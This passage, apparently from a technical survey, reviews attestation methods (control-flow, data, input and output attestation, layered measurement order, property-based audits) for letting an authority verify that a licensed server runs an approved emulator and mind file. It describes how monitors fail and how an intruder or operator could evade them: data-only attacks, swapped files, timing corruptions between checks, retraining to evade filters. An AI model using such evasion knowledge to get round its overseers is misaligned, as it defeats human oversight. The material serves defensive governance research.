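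The design also suits the licence in one respect, because a remote authority could learn from one launch quote that path checking was compulsory, without receiving the path itself. This is possible because the program's launch measurement includes the hash of its checking enclave, and the program can't run unless that enclave is attached. The authority would still have to trust the monitor and the processor, and the threat model excludes physical attacks, which the company is well placed to attempt.

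*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (October 2026) describes a protected domain on ARM processors that could similarly shield a path recorder, without a second enclave.

### Libraries, threads and reading the log

Large programs load shared libraries as they run, and each library adds blocks and moves to the graph. Ammar and colleagues found that designs for control-flow attestation generally don't support this, since most are for small devices whose software is a single file. ScaRR's threat model excludes code that the program loads dynamically, including code from just-in-time compilers, which produce machine instructions during a run. ReCFA has similar exclusions. An emulator that used such a compiler for speed would run code that didn't exist when the verifier prepared its graph.

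Concurrent threads cause a different problem. Suppose two threads each pass through 30 branches, and the recorder adds all 60 to one chain. Even if each thread follows a fixed path, the branches can interleave in about 10¹⁷ ways, each giving a different digest. ScaRR avoids this by labelling each report with its thread. The verifier can then check each thread's path, but separate paths don't show the exact order in which the threads acted on shared data. On small devices, interrupts can also change a program's path without appearing in the log, and one design in Ammar and colleagues' survey is intended mainly to prevent this.

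The least studied part is what the verifier does with the evidence. Ammar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most papers either left this for future work or made simple checks that the machine could have made itself, and they found only two that went further. One generates a cryptographic proof that the path stayed within the graph, so the verifier need not see the path. The other trains a neural network on earlier logs to recognise unusual ones. Nobody had yet shown in practice that analysing logs remotely could uncover complex attacks and their causes. TRACES was used to find the cause of one simple attack, in a program deliberately made faulty for the demonstration.

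An emulator's log would be especially hard to judge, because the emulator's legitimate path could vary with everything the emulated mind did, and an unapproved mind could also produce an entirely legitimate path.

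## Attesting inputs, data and outputs

A log of every branch shows the order in which a program ran its instructions, but not the values they used. An attacker who changes only the values may therefore do harm without causing an illegal jump. *LO-FAT* (2017), an early hardware design for control-flow attestation, left out attacks that don't affect the execution path and described them as an open research problem.

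### Attacks that keep the path legal

*DIALED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2021) gives the example of a device that injects medicine. Its program keeps eight dose settings in a list, which is close in memory to a number that selects which electrical output to switch on. The program accepts a new setting and a position for it but doesn't check that the position is inside the list, so a position past the end can overwrite the output number. If the new setting is zero, the program works out the dose, passes its safety check and waits for the correct length of time with every output switched off. The patient gets no medicine, even though the program takes the same branches as in a correct run.

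Loop counts, which revealed the changed dose in C-FLAT's syringe-pump test, don't help here because none of them changes.

Ammar and colleagues divide data-only attacks into two kinds. In data-oriented programming, the attacker corrupts the variables that control branches and loops to chain steps the program allows into a new computation. A complete path log records these steps, so a verifier might notice, for example, that a loop ran ten thousand times instead of ten. In direct data manipulation, the attacker only changes a value. If no later branch depends on that value, the log is identical to that of a correct run, and the verifier needs evidence about the data to detect the attack.

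### Recording data as well as branches

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) checks important variables each time a program uses them. In the paper's example, a robotic arm receives commands over a network. Each command specifies an operation, such as moving the arm, and its parameters, such as the new position. A faulty routine for reading a sensor lets an attacker overwrite the parameters, so the arm carries out an authorised operation but moves to the wrong place.

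OAT adds instructions wherever the program's normal code stores or reads a critical variable. A store sends the value to a recorder in TrustZone's secure world. At each later read, the recorder checks that:

value just before the read = value just after the last normal store

Suppose the normal code stores the position 40 and the faulty sensor routine overwrites it with 90. That routine isn't supposed to change the position, so it has no added instructions and the recorder still holds 40. The mismatch sets a flag in the signed report.

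In tests on five embedded programs, OAT slowed execution by 2.7 per cent on average and made the programs 13 per cent larger, including the overhead of recording the path. The verifier took 1.89 seconds on average to check an operation. Sun and colleagues tested detection only on faults they inserted themselves. The low average overhead depends on programs storing critical variables fairly rarely, because recording each store takes about 11 microseconds. Even a program that did nothing else could record only about 90,000 stores a second, far too few for an emulator that constantly updates a large mind.

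OAT would also accept a wrong value that arrived through the normal code. If the company told the emulator to open an unlicensed mind file, the emulator would store that file's name properly and read the same name back.

DIALED records a program's inputs, which include any argument passed to the program and any value it reads from outside its stack, the area of memory that holds its local variables. The verifier already has the code and receives the path and the inputs, so it can repeat the computation and find where a value went wrong. For the medicine device, it would find that the position was outside the list. Programmers don't have to mark any variables as critical, which OAT sometimes requires.

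This works well for short operations with few inputs. An emulator would keep the mind outside its stack, so DIALED would log each part of the mind whenever the emulator read it. If one step read a whole 1-terabyte mind, the log for that step would be at least a terabyte. To check the log, the verifier would also have to run the mind again, which raises the same moral problem as rerunning training or experience in Shavit's scheme.

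A third system, LiteHAX, by Dessouky, Abera and colleagues, uses hardware to track control-flow and data-flow events and reports them to the verifier. Its designers built it on a RISC-V chip and describe the overhead as minimal. *DIALED* compares LiteHAX's circuits with a much smaller processor, the MSP430, which has 1,904 lookup tables and 691 registers, and LiteHAX's circuits are large by comparison.

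| Design | What it adds to the path record | Hardware it needs | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAT | A check on critical variables | ARM TrustZone | 2.7% more running time and 13% more code, including path recording |
| LiteHAX | A record of data-flow events | 1,596 lookup tables and 2,128 registers | "Minimal" |
| DIALED | A log of inputs | 302 lookup tables and 44 registers | 1–20% more running time and code than path recording alone |

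### Why the path doesn't identify the mind

These schemes were designed for attacks that corrupt a program's data. The licence's problem is simpler, because the company can give an uncorrupted emulator a different mind file. Judging from present AI models, a path record might reveal little of that change.

In a dense layer of a neural network, every input contributes to every output. With two inputs and two outputs, the program calculates:

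yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, W holds the weights, and i is 1 for the first output and 2 for the second. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, and the company could load either of two weight files:

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the first output | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Weights for the second output | 3 and −1 | −1 and 4 |
| First output | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
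| Second output | 6 − 1 = 5 | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| Recorded path | Two outputs, two multiplications each | Two outputs, two multiplications each |

The two weight files produce different outputs, but the program runs the same instructions in the same order and reads the same memory addresses, so even a perfect path record would be identical for both. The layer's size determines how many times the loop repeats, so any two weight files of the same shape give the same record.

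Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018), in *Privado*, studied this property to keep models and users' data private inside enclaves. They note that matrix multiplication performs the same operations whatever the values, and that such operations make up over 90 per cent of the computation in many networks. The main exceptions they found were small steps that keep or replace a number, such as ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the inputs in the example were 5 and 1, the first file would give 7 and 14, but the second would give 11 and −1. A program that implements ReLU with a branch would then take a different path for the second file.

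By observing those branches, Grover and colleagues could guess the digit in a handwritten image with 97 per cent accuracy and the subject of a small colour photograph with 71 per cent accuracy. But they knew which model was running and were trying to learn about the input. An authority trying to identify the model would have to know the input and run most of the model to work out which branches the approved weights should produce.

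Programmers can also remove the branches. Grover and colleagues built a tool that replaces them with a processor instruction that selects one of two values without jumping. The converted networks ran 17 per cent slower on average. The tool is meant to hide both the weights and the user's data from an observer. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) calls such a computation oblivious, meaning that its branches, loop lengths and memory addresses don't depend on secret data. The more oblivious an emulator is, the less the authority can learn from its path about the mind.

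Larger systems have other steps that vary:

- Some language models route each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *MoEcho* (2025) explains that the choice of experts correlates strongly with the text.
- Some networks with very wide layers calculate only the neurons likely to matter for a given input. Qu and colleagues' system does this, but hides which neurons it selects.
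- A language model usually picks each new token partly at random, so the sampling code may take different branches on two runs with the same weights.
- The model stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit, so the number of passes through the main loop shows how long the answer was.

These steps depend on the input or on chance as well as on the weights. Recording them could also expose users. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends treating routing records as sensitive, since someone who obtained them might recover a user's prompt. Before the model runs, the tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table, and *OTRO* (2026) warns that the addresses the tokenizer reads can reveal the prompt directly. Two models with the same tokenizer would produce the same lookups, so recording them would not identify the model.

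By contrast, a bytecode interpreter's path through its own code follows the program it is reading. Bytecode is a list of simple instructions, and the interpreter has a separate piece of code for each type, so to add two numbers it jumps to the code for addition. Puddu, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments*, ran WebAssembly bytecode inside an SGX enclave and recovered most of its instructions from outside with high accuracy. They recovered far less from ordinary machine code. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) adds that WebAssembly has only 172 core instructions, and that the interpreter runs several machine instructions for each (eight for an addition in one interpreter), which makes the bytecode instructions easier to tell apart.

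An emulator's path could therefore help to identify a mind file made up largely of instructions. If the file consisted of numbers that the emulator always processed in the same way, as in a dense network, the path would show little more than the file's size, so the authority would need a hash of the file itself.

### Measuring everything that enters

An attacker outside an enclave can corrupt the program inside only by sending it something. Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a paper presented in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference, therefore propose external-input attestation. Their system hashes everything that enters the enclave from outside before the program can use it. In the version for AMD's SEV-SNP, each input goes through these steps:

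1. The host program passes the input to a recorder, which runs at the most privileged level inside the protected virtual machine. The launch measurement covers the recorder.
2. The recorder copies the input into a buffer that the host program and the guest's operating system can't reach.
3. It hashes the copy and adds the hash to a running chain.
4. It sets a flag to mark the input as measured.
5. The enclave's program checks the flag, reads the input, and clears the buffer and the flag.

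The copy prevents the host from changing an input after the recorder has hashed it. The flag prevents the host from making the program process an input again without a new measurement.

The chain grows in the same way as a TPM register, so an extra, missing or reordered input changes its final value.

Huang and colleagues argue that this exposes any attack that begins with an unexpected input. The recorder adds the first malicious input to the chain before the program processes it. Even if that input gives the attacker full control of the program, they can't reach the recorder or reverse the hash. If the launch measurement and the final chain value are both correct, the program started in the right state and received only the expected inputs.

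The operating system's replies to the program's requests also count as inputs, because a false reply could be an attack. Ordinary interruptions, after which the program continues from exactly the same state, don't count. The program halts if it receives an unexpected type of interruption.

The verifier has to know what the inputs should have been. Huang and colleagues restrict the system to two situations. In the first, the inputs are public, as with a published training dataset, so anyone can compute the expected chain. In the second, the verifier is the user who sent the inputs, and software on the user's side updates the expected value with each message. Several users can share a program only if they are willing to share their inputs.

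The overhead was small when the program did a lot of computing for each input. Training two small image-recognition networks took 0.4 to 5.9 per cent longer, depending on how many images the program received at once. Using the trained networks took 0.5 to 18.3 per cent longer. In a separate version for Penglai, the RISC-V enclave system, training a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters took 0.47 per cent longer, and database commands took 0.3 to 1.4 per cent longer. The Penglai tests ran on an emulated processor. Huang and colleagues tested detection on two small programs they wrote with memory errors, so their case for security depends mainly on argument.

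In the GPT-2 test, the host passed the model's parameters into the enclave along with the training data, so the chain covered both. The emulator could receive its mind file in the same way, and the chain would then identify the file. However, the present SEV-SNP version takes 1.51 milliseconds to hash each 4-kilobyte page, so loading a 1-terabyte mind file would take more than four days. Duddu and He's system hashed model weights about a hundred times faster, which suggests that most of this delay is avoidable.

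The authority knows which mind file to expect, but not what people will say to the mind afterwards. The company could send the authority a list of the hashes of all the inputs, which is enough to recompute the chain without revealing the conversations. The authority could then confirm that the emulator had loaded the approved file and see how many inputs followed and in what order, but it couldn't tell whether one of them contained a second mind.

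Huang and colleagues also assume that the user's own inputs are harmless, and treat any fault those inputs trigger as a reliability problem rather than an attack. Under the licence, however, the user is the company. If it sent an input that exploited a fault in the emulator, the chain would still match the company's list. The authority would therefore have to inspect the inputs or require the approved emulator to accept only inputs of a limited type.

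### Proving that a program ran

Evidence about the inputs does not show that the approved code produced the output. A verifier might attest the memory of a remote thermometer and find the approved code, but the device might never have run that code, and other software could have fabricated the temperature it reported.

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, designed a system, now known as APEX, to rule this out on small processors. The verifier names a piece of code and sends a challenge. The device runs the code and then computes an authentication tag over the code, its output and the challenge. A hardware monitor ensures that the tag is valid only if:

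- the expected code was in memory and stayed unchanged;
- the processor ran it from its first instruction to its proper end, without interruption;
- the output came from that run, and nothing else altered it.

SMART, an earlier design, attested code before starting it. This showed only that the code began to run, because malware could interrupt it and never let it resume, or the device could restart halfway through. APEX instead runs the code first and attests afterwards. It adds about 2 per cent more registers and 12 per cent more lookup tables to the processor, and the verifier doesn't need a list of legal execution paths.

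APEX doesn't record the code's execution path or its inputs. If the code has a memory error, an attacker might still divert it between its first and last instructions, or corrupt a value that it uses. DIALED is built on APEX and uses APEX's protected output to deliver logs of the execution path and the inputs.

The ban on interruptions is a more practical obstacle, because many devices have to handle urgent tasks at fixed times and can't wait for a long computation to finish. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, allow other software to interrupt the program, as long as the verifier can detect any interference. Their system, PEARTS, uses TrustZone to protect the program's code, the memory it uses and the point where it should resume.

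The verifier also needs a record of where each interruption happened, how long it lasted and what caused it. If a program asks to wait 10 seconds for a sensor to warm up, for instance, malware could wake the program early and make it read the sensor before it's ready, without changing any value in memory. Joia Neto and colleagues built PEARTS on a single-core ARM chip with FreeRTOS, a common operating system for small devices, and didn't have to modify FreeRTOS. They describe the overhead as relatively small.

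An emulator that runs for months has no single end point at which to prove its execution, but each step of the emulation could be a separate execution whose output includes the mind's new state. The emulator would need something like PEARTS's tolerance of interruptions, because a server constantly switches between tasks. It would also run on many processor cores at once, which neither system supports.

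### Tying an output to a quote

Servers can get part of this assurance from hardware they already have. A TPM's quote has a field that normally holds only the verifier's nonce, but it can also hold a hash of an output.

In a trial with a software TPM, Sokolov created a record of an AI agent's action, hashed the action's outcome, and combined the hash with a fresh nonce in the data for the quote. When Sokolov presented a different outcome with the same valid quote, the check failed. The check therefore detects any outcome replaced after the TPM has signed the quote.

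The agent's record and outcome were synthetic and no model produced them, so the trial tested the binding but not whether a model's real output would reach the quote unaltered. A TPM will sign any hash it receives from software with permission to request quotes, so an intruder who took over the emulator after launch could get a signature on an invented output. To rule this out, the authority would have to know that only approved code could request the quote and that this code was still intact.

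Sokolov points out that a verifier often can't catch an invented output by running the model again on the same input, because many models generate text partly at random. The binding shows that a particular output was tied to a particular platform state, but not that the model would produce that output again.

A rerun would require the machine to record the model, the sampling settings and the exact starting state of its random-number generator. Even then, rounding could change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 1,000 when it adds 1,000 and 4, so subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. If it subtracts 1,000 before adding 4, it gets 4. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between machines or between runs. A small difference may change one word, and every later word depends on it. The rerun would therefore also need the same numerical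 software and a fixed order of operations.

Sokolov mentions cryptographic proofs of model execution as an alternative. These prove something about the computation itself, whereas a quote proves something about the machine. The two can fail in different ways, so a verifier could use both.

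## Ordering the checks and judging the result

The hash of a mind file, the record of an emulator's path and the hash of an output all come from software on the company's server. Anyone who controls that software can make it report the approved values. The authority therefore needs evidence that each measuring component was sound when it took its measurement, and that evidence depends on the order of the checks.

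### Measuring from the bottom up

In layered attestation, deeper and better protected components measure the ones above them. In *Principles of Layered Attestation*, Rowe (2016) worked out what order the measurements should follow. Rowe assumes that measurement can detect corruption but not prevent it, and asks what an attacker would have to do to escape detection.

Suppose the server has three layers, from bottom to top: a small monitor, a kernel, and an emulator. The root of trust measured the monitor at boot. The monitor can check the running kernel, and the kernel can hash the emulator's code. An intruder altered the emulator last week. The authority now sends a nonce, and the server makes two checks four seconds apart.

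| Order | 10:00:00 | 10:00:04 | What the intruder must do to escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom up | The monitor checks the kernel | The kernel hashes the emulator | Take over the kernel within four seconds |
| Top down | The kernel hashes the emulator | The monitor checks the kernel | Take over the kernel at any earlier time, then repair it within four seconds |

Rowe suggests that it may be easier to repair software quickly than to corrupt it quickly. The top-down order is therefore weaker, even though the same two checks pass.

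The general result is known as the "recent or deep" theorem. For any component t, let D₁(t) be the components that measure t, together with anything those components need in order to run properly. Let D₂(t) be the same set worked out for each member of D₁(t). If t is the emulator, D₁(t) is the kernel and D₂(t) is the monitor. Suppose the machine measured everything in D₁(t) before it measured t, and no result showed a problem. If t was corrupt all the same, the attacker must have done at least one of two things:

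- corrupted a component in D₁(t) after its own measurement (a recent corruption);
- corrupted a component in D₂(t) at some earlier time (a deep corruption).

The proof is short. In the example, it goes as follows:

1. The kernel reported a good hash for a bad emulator. A sound kernel would have reported the true hash, so the kernel was corrupt at that moment.
2. If the kernel was sound when the monitor checked it, someone corrupted it between the two checks.
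3. If the kernel was already corrupt when the monitor checked it, the monitor gave a false result, so someone had corrupted the monitor.

The monitor itself may have been last measured at a boot months ago, so an intruder could have had months to corrupt it. The bottom layer therefore has to be the hardest to attack.

D₁(t) includes more than the measuring program because a sound program can still be deceived. In Rowe's example, a corrupt kernel can hide an infected directory from a virus scanner. The machine should check both the scanner and the kernel before the scan.

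The theorem assumes that a sound component always measures correctly, but Rowe acknowledges that real components don't. A harmless change to a program gives it a different hash, and a runtime check that examines only some of a program's data can miss corruption elsewhere.

### Proving the order

The authority sees only the quotes, so the quotes must also show the order of the checks. Rowe compares three ways of recording the results in a TPM.

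If all the components extend one register, the entries have a definite order, but a corrupt component can add entries that the others should have made. Giving each component its own register prevents this, but the quote then no longer shows which component's entry came first.

Rowe solves this by nesting the quotes. The TPM signs the monitor's register together with the nonce. The kernel adds that quote to its own register before adding the emulator's hash. Nobody could have produced the first quote before the nonce arrived, so the kernel must have recorded the emulator's hash after the monitor recorded its result.

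This proves the order in which the measurements were recorded, but not the order in which they were taken, because the kernel could have hashed the emulator earlier and held the result back. Rowe therefore requires sound components to record only their latest measurement, and to measure again whenever a component they depend on has been checked again. If they follow these rules, a clean set of quotes means either that the machine measured from the bottom up or that the attacker made a recent or deep corruption anyway. Rowe concedes that the rules would be hard to enforce on an ordinary operating system.

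### What changes when a system runs for months

Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, including Rowe, built a layered system on ordinary Linux for *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026). Their machine passes emails from a restricted network to a more open one, and every email must go through approved programs that rewrite and filter it.

A malicious email might take over the program that reads it. Thomas and colleagues start a new process for each email instead of inspecting that program's memory, so a corrupted process never handles the next email. They can't restart the kernel for each email, so they recheck it with a tool called LKIM, which examines the kernel's code and the data structures that direct its behaviour, such as the system call table. An intruder who wants lasting control of the kernel usually has to change some of this code or data.

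They also try to keep a brief intrusion from doing permanent damage. An intruder who copied the signing key could forge evidence long after leaving the machine. The key therefore stays in the TPM, which signs only if the boot registers hold the approved values.

An attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM took 5.05. With an attestation every 15 seconds, the machine processed 1.3 per cent fewer emails. The tests used a software TPM. The system detected or blocked altered boot files, a malicious kernel module and replaced programs.

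Thomas and colleagues then used a formal analysis to search for combinations of corruptions and repairs that would escape detection. It found none, provided that the attacker:

- can't tamper with the hardware or its built-in firmware;
- can't change the security policies without first corrupting the kernel;
- can't corrupt a component in the few seconds after an attestation begins;
- hasn't designed the attack around the details of the attestation system.

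Relaxing any of these conditions allowed an attack to succeed. The last condition is necessary partly because LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is checking, which breaks the bottom-up rule. The researchers suggest using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to give LKIM direct, read-only access to the kernel's memory, but they haven't built this version.

These conditions are reasonable to assume for an outside intruder but doubtful for the licensed company, which owns the hardware, can study the attestation system at leisure, and can see each nonce arrive.

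### The verifier's procedure

The authority should examine the evidence in the order in which each part depends on the last:

1. Authenticate the root of trust. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, and the manufacturer must not have revoked the key or the firmware version.
2. Check freshness. The quote must contain the nonce just sent and arrive before the deadline. The authority should also note when the machine took each measurement.
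3. Compare the launch values with the reference values. These should cover the kernel, its measurement policy and any loader.
4. Replay the log of files loaded since launch. The result must match the signed register, and every file must be on the approved list.
5. Check the data file. The mind file's hash must be an approved one, and the approved emulator must have reported it. If the mind learns, the signed record of its changes must continue from the last check.
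6. Read the runtime evidence, starting with the kernel and then going on to the emulator's code, path and inputs.
7. Decide whether to renew permission to run, investigate or suspend the licence.

As with measured boot, a failure at any step casts doubt on the evidence after it.

Thomas and colleagues describe a system for sharing confidential documents in which the verifier issues a machine a short-lived certificate after each successful check, and other machines deal only with certificate holders. The authority could similarly approve only emulators that stop when their certificate expires. If certificates lasted 24 hours and the server renewed them every hour, a network fault of a few hours would not stop the emulator, but a company that stopped answering could run the mind for at most another day.

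### Missing reports, unknown hashes and false alarms

A missing report doesn't prove that the company did anything wrong, but the authority can't count it as a pass. The certificate should expire. The emulator should then save the mind's state and pause, so that a broken cable doesn't destroy anyone. If reports still don't arrive, the authority should send an inspector to the site.

An unknown hash may belong to a routine update or to a forbidden program. The authority should withhold renewal and ask the company for the file. If the file is a harmless update, the authority can add its hash to the list. If the company can't or won't explain the file, the authority should treat it as a breach. The authority can act immediately, without this inquiry, if a hash is on a list of withdrawn or malicious software.

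False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones. Suppose the authority licenses 1,000 servers and one of them is running something forbidden. If the checks always catch that server but also fail 1 per cent of the others, about 11 servers will fail, and about 10 of those will be false alarms. Officials could dismiss the real violation along with the rest, so the authority should close a case only when someone has found the cause, and then correct any reference value that was wrong.

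A failed check still needs an explanation even if a second attempt passes, because an intruder may have repaired the machine between the two.

### Four ways to break the licence

If the company replaces the approved emulator, the procedure stops at step 3 when the launch digest covers the emulator, or at step 4 when the kernel logs the emulator as it loads. Any hash of the mind file that the replacement reports can't be trusted.

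In the second case, the company starts the right software, but an intruder changes the emulator's code in memory a week later. The launch values and the log remain correct, so only runtime evidence, such as a new hash of the code, can reveal the change.

The company is most likely to be tempted by the third case, in which it gives the genuine emulator an unapproved mind file and only step 5 fails.

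Finally, someone may alter the approved mind while it is running. The load-time hash will still be correct, so the authority needs a later hash of the mind's state. If the mind also learns, the authority needs the signed record of each change too.

| Method | Swapped emulator | Intruder alters the emulator after launch | Unapproved mind file | Approved mind altered while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
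| Launch measurement | Yes, if it covers the emulator | No | Only if it covers the mind file | No |
| Log of loaded files | Yes, if the policy covers programs | Only if the intruder runs a new file | Only if the policy covers data files | No |
| Repeated hash of the code | Yes | Yes, if the change is present at a check | No | No |
| Record of the last change to the code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Path record | Yes, if it includes a hash of the code | Yes, if the path becomes illegal | Rarely | Rarely |
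| Hash of the mind file at loading | No | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated hash of the mind | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the mind is meant to stay fixed |
| Signed record of each state | No | No | Yes, from the first state | Yes, unless the change came through permitted inputs |
| Record of inputs | No | Only if the attack began with an unexpected input | Yes, if the file enters as an input | Only if the change came through an input |

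Each "yes" assumes that the components producing the evidence are sound. No single method detects all four breaches, but a launch measurement combined with a hash of the mind file, taken when it loads, detects the two that the company can commit without breaking into anything. Detecting the other two requires runtime methods.

### Whether a locked-down system needs runtime checks

Designers can avoid most runtime checks by making the system so small and restricted that little can go wrong after launch. Thomas and colleagues give this approach some support. Under their rule, a short-lived process that handles a single input needs no rechecking, and they expect designers to prefer such processes almost everywhere above the kernel.

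The company could partly apply this rule to the emulator by saving the mind's state, ending the emulator and starting a fresh copy. This would remove any malicious code from the emulator's memory. But loading a 1-terabyte mind at 10 gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds, so the company couldn't restart the emulator for every sentence in a conversation. A daily restart would take only about 0.1 per cent of the day, but an intruder could still stay in memory for most of a day. Any damage to the saved mind would also survive the restart.

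Thomas and colleagues require runtime attestation for long-lived services that handle untrusted inputs, rather than for all long-running software. A program that runs for years but accepts no outside input gives an attacker much less opportunity. Rehashing code also adds little if the hardware already prevents anyone from changing it.

The licensed emulator needs runtime evidence because it runs for months and takes its inputs from the party the authority suspects. Locking the system down would still reduce what the authority has to recheck. If the emulator can't load or alter code, the authority can concentrate on the kernel and the mind's state.

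### Testing a property instead of matching a hash

None of these checks shows whether an unfamiliar program is acceptable. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites a 2004 argument that a hash identifies a program but does not guarantee anything about what it does.

Property-based attestation instead gives the verifier evidence that the program has some property, such as passing a security test. In Imamura's scheme, the developer doesn't have to show the verifier the code:

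1. A public build program, running in an enclave, compiles the secret source code. It issues a certificate that links the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program.
2. A public audit program, also in an enclave, tests the same source. Its certificate contains the hash of the source, the test settings and the results.
3. The running server produces an ordinary quote.
4. The verifier checks that the quote's measurement matches the one in the build certificate, and that both certificates refer to the same source and build settings.

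A file of AI weights needs no build certificate. The audit program runs a benchmark on the weights and certifies the score together with the weights' hash. The server's measured software reports the hash of the weights it loads. The authority could use this method to approve any mind file that passed certain tests, without seeing the file.

The company could run many tests and present only the best results, so the authority would have to choose the tests. Even then, a good score covers only the situations tested. If the mind learns, the certificate would apply only to its starting state. Testing a conscious mind would also subject it to whatever the test involved.

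Imamura's prototype is much simpler than any of this. It checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it for security faults and produces a certificate, but it doesn't test a model.

### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman propose a more flexible kind of audit. A digital mind with full access to a private computer would inspect it, report whether it found criminal activity, and discard its memories of the inspection. The inspector's source code might be public, so everyone could verify how it worked.

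Such an inspector could look for things that no list of hashes covers, such as a second mind on the approved mind's simulated computer. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that regulation may have to reach minds that an AI creates and abuses entirely within its own thoughts.

The company would want proof that the inspector keeps no private information after an inspection. An enclave could provide some, because its quote would show that the published inspector was running, and the enclave could erase its memory afterwards. If the inspector output only yes or no, each inspection could reveal at most one bit of private information, apart from any leak through timing.

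The authority would want proof that the inspector saw the real contents of the machine. A corrupt kernel could return harmless data when the inspector read memory, so the machine would have to check the kernel first. Bostrom and Shulman add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. An inspector might find encrypted data and be unable to tell what computation it belonged to.

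Publishing the code may not show whether the inspector is honest either. Bostrom and Shulman note elsewhere that even if an AI is trustworthy, humans would find this hard to verify. For AIs that enforce treaties, they suggest that the less technically capable side should design the AI and the more capable side inspect it, which makes it harder to hide a function from either side. If the company had more expertise, the authority would build the inspector and the company would examine it. This fails if the authority can't build a capable enough inspector. Nobody has built such an inspector yet, although Imamura's audit program does something similar on a small scale. It examines private code in an enclave and releases only the results.

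### How ready the methods are

Samar Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, published two surveys in 2026 that rate methods for governing AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April and *Beyond Training* in September.

| Method | Survey | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | *Hardware-Level Governance* | Usable now |
| Remote attestation tied to a licence that must be renewed | *Hardware-Level Governance* | Near-term on existing commercial hardware, but needs research to withstand strong adversaries |
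| Enclaves that prove properties of work on AI chips | *Hardware-Level Governance* | Needs research |
| Enclave attestation of a model in use | *Beyond Training* | Near-term, roughly two to three years |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | *Beyond Training* | Needs research, roughly five to ten years |
| A cryptographic proof for each output | *Beyond Training* | Needs research, roughly five to ten years |

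The two surveys rate enclaves differently because they are about different uses. The April survey is about large training runs, and notes that the GPU protection then available didn't cover work spread over several GPUs. The September survey is about models that companies offer to customers. Ansari blames the delay there on providers' product decisions, not missing technology.

*Beyond Training* also rates 20 methods against different adversaries. It rates enclave attestation as adequate against a deployer (its term for the licensed company) with medium resources, assuming providers offer it. Against a state that runs its own models, it rates no method as adequate and only three, including enclave attestation, as partly effective. It finds attestation more useful than output filters against someone who has retrained a model, because retraining can teach the model to evade the filters, while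 attestation can show that the model has changed.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods for readiness and agreed on five. Some of the ratings against adversaries are hard to explain. Enclave attestation, for example, is rated adequate against a deployer with medium resources but not against one with few. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single rating.

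Enclave attestation is only partly effective against a state because a state might compromise the manufacturer's keys or attestation service. That would break the root of trust and defeat every method here. Rowe's theorem excludes corruption of the root for this reason, not because Rowe thinks the root can't be corrupted. Someone with a machine's signing key could sign false launch values, logs, mind-file hashes and runtime evidence, all of which would pass the authority's procedure.

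This doesn't always take a state's resources. Imamura cites researchers who extracted signing keys from current enclave platforms with one of the cheap physical attacks. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the machines that issue audit certificates. The same reasoning applies to the licensed server, and the authority could also send inspectors to check its hardware.
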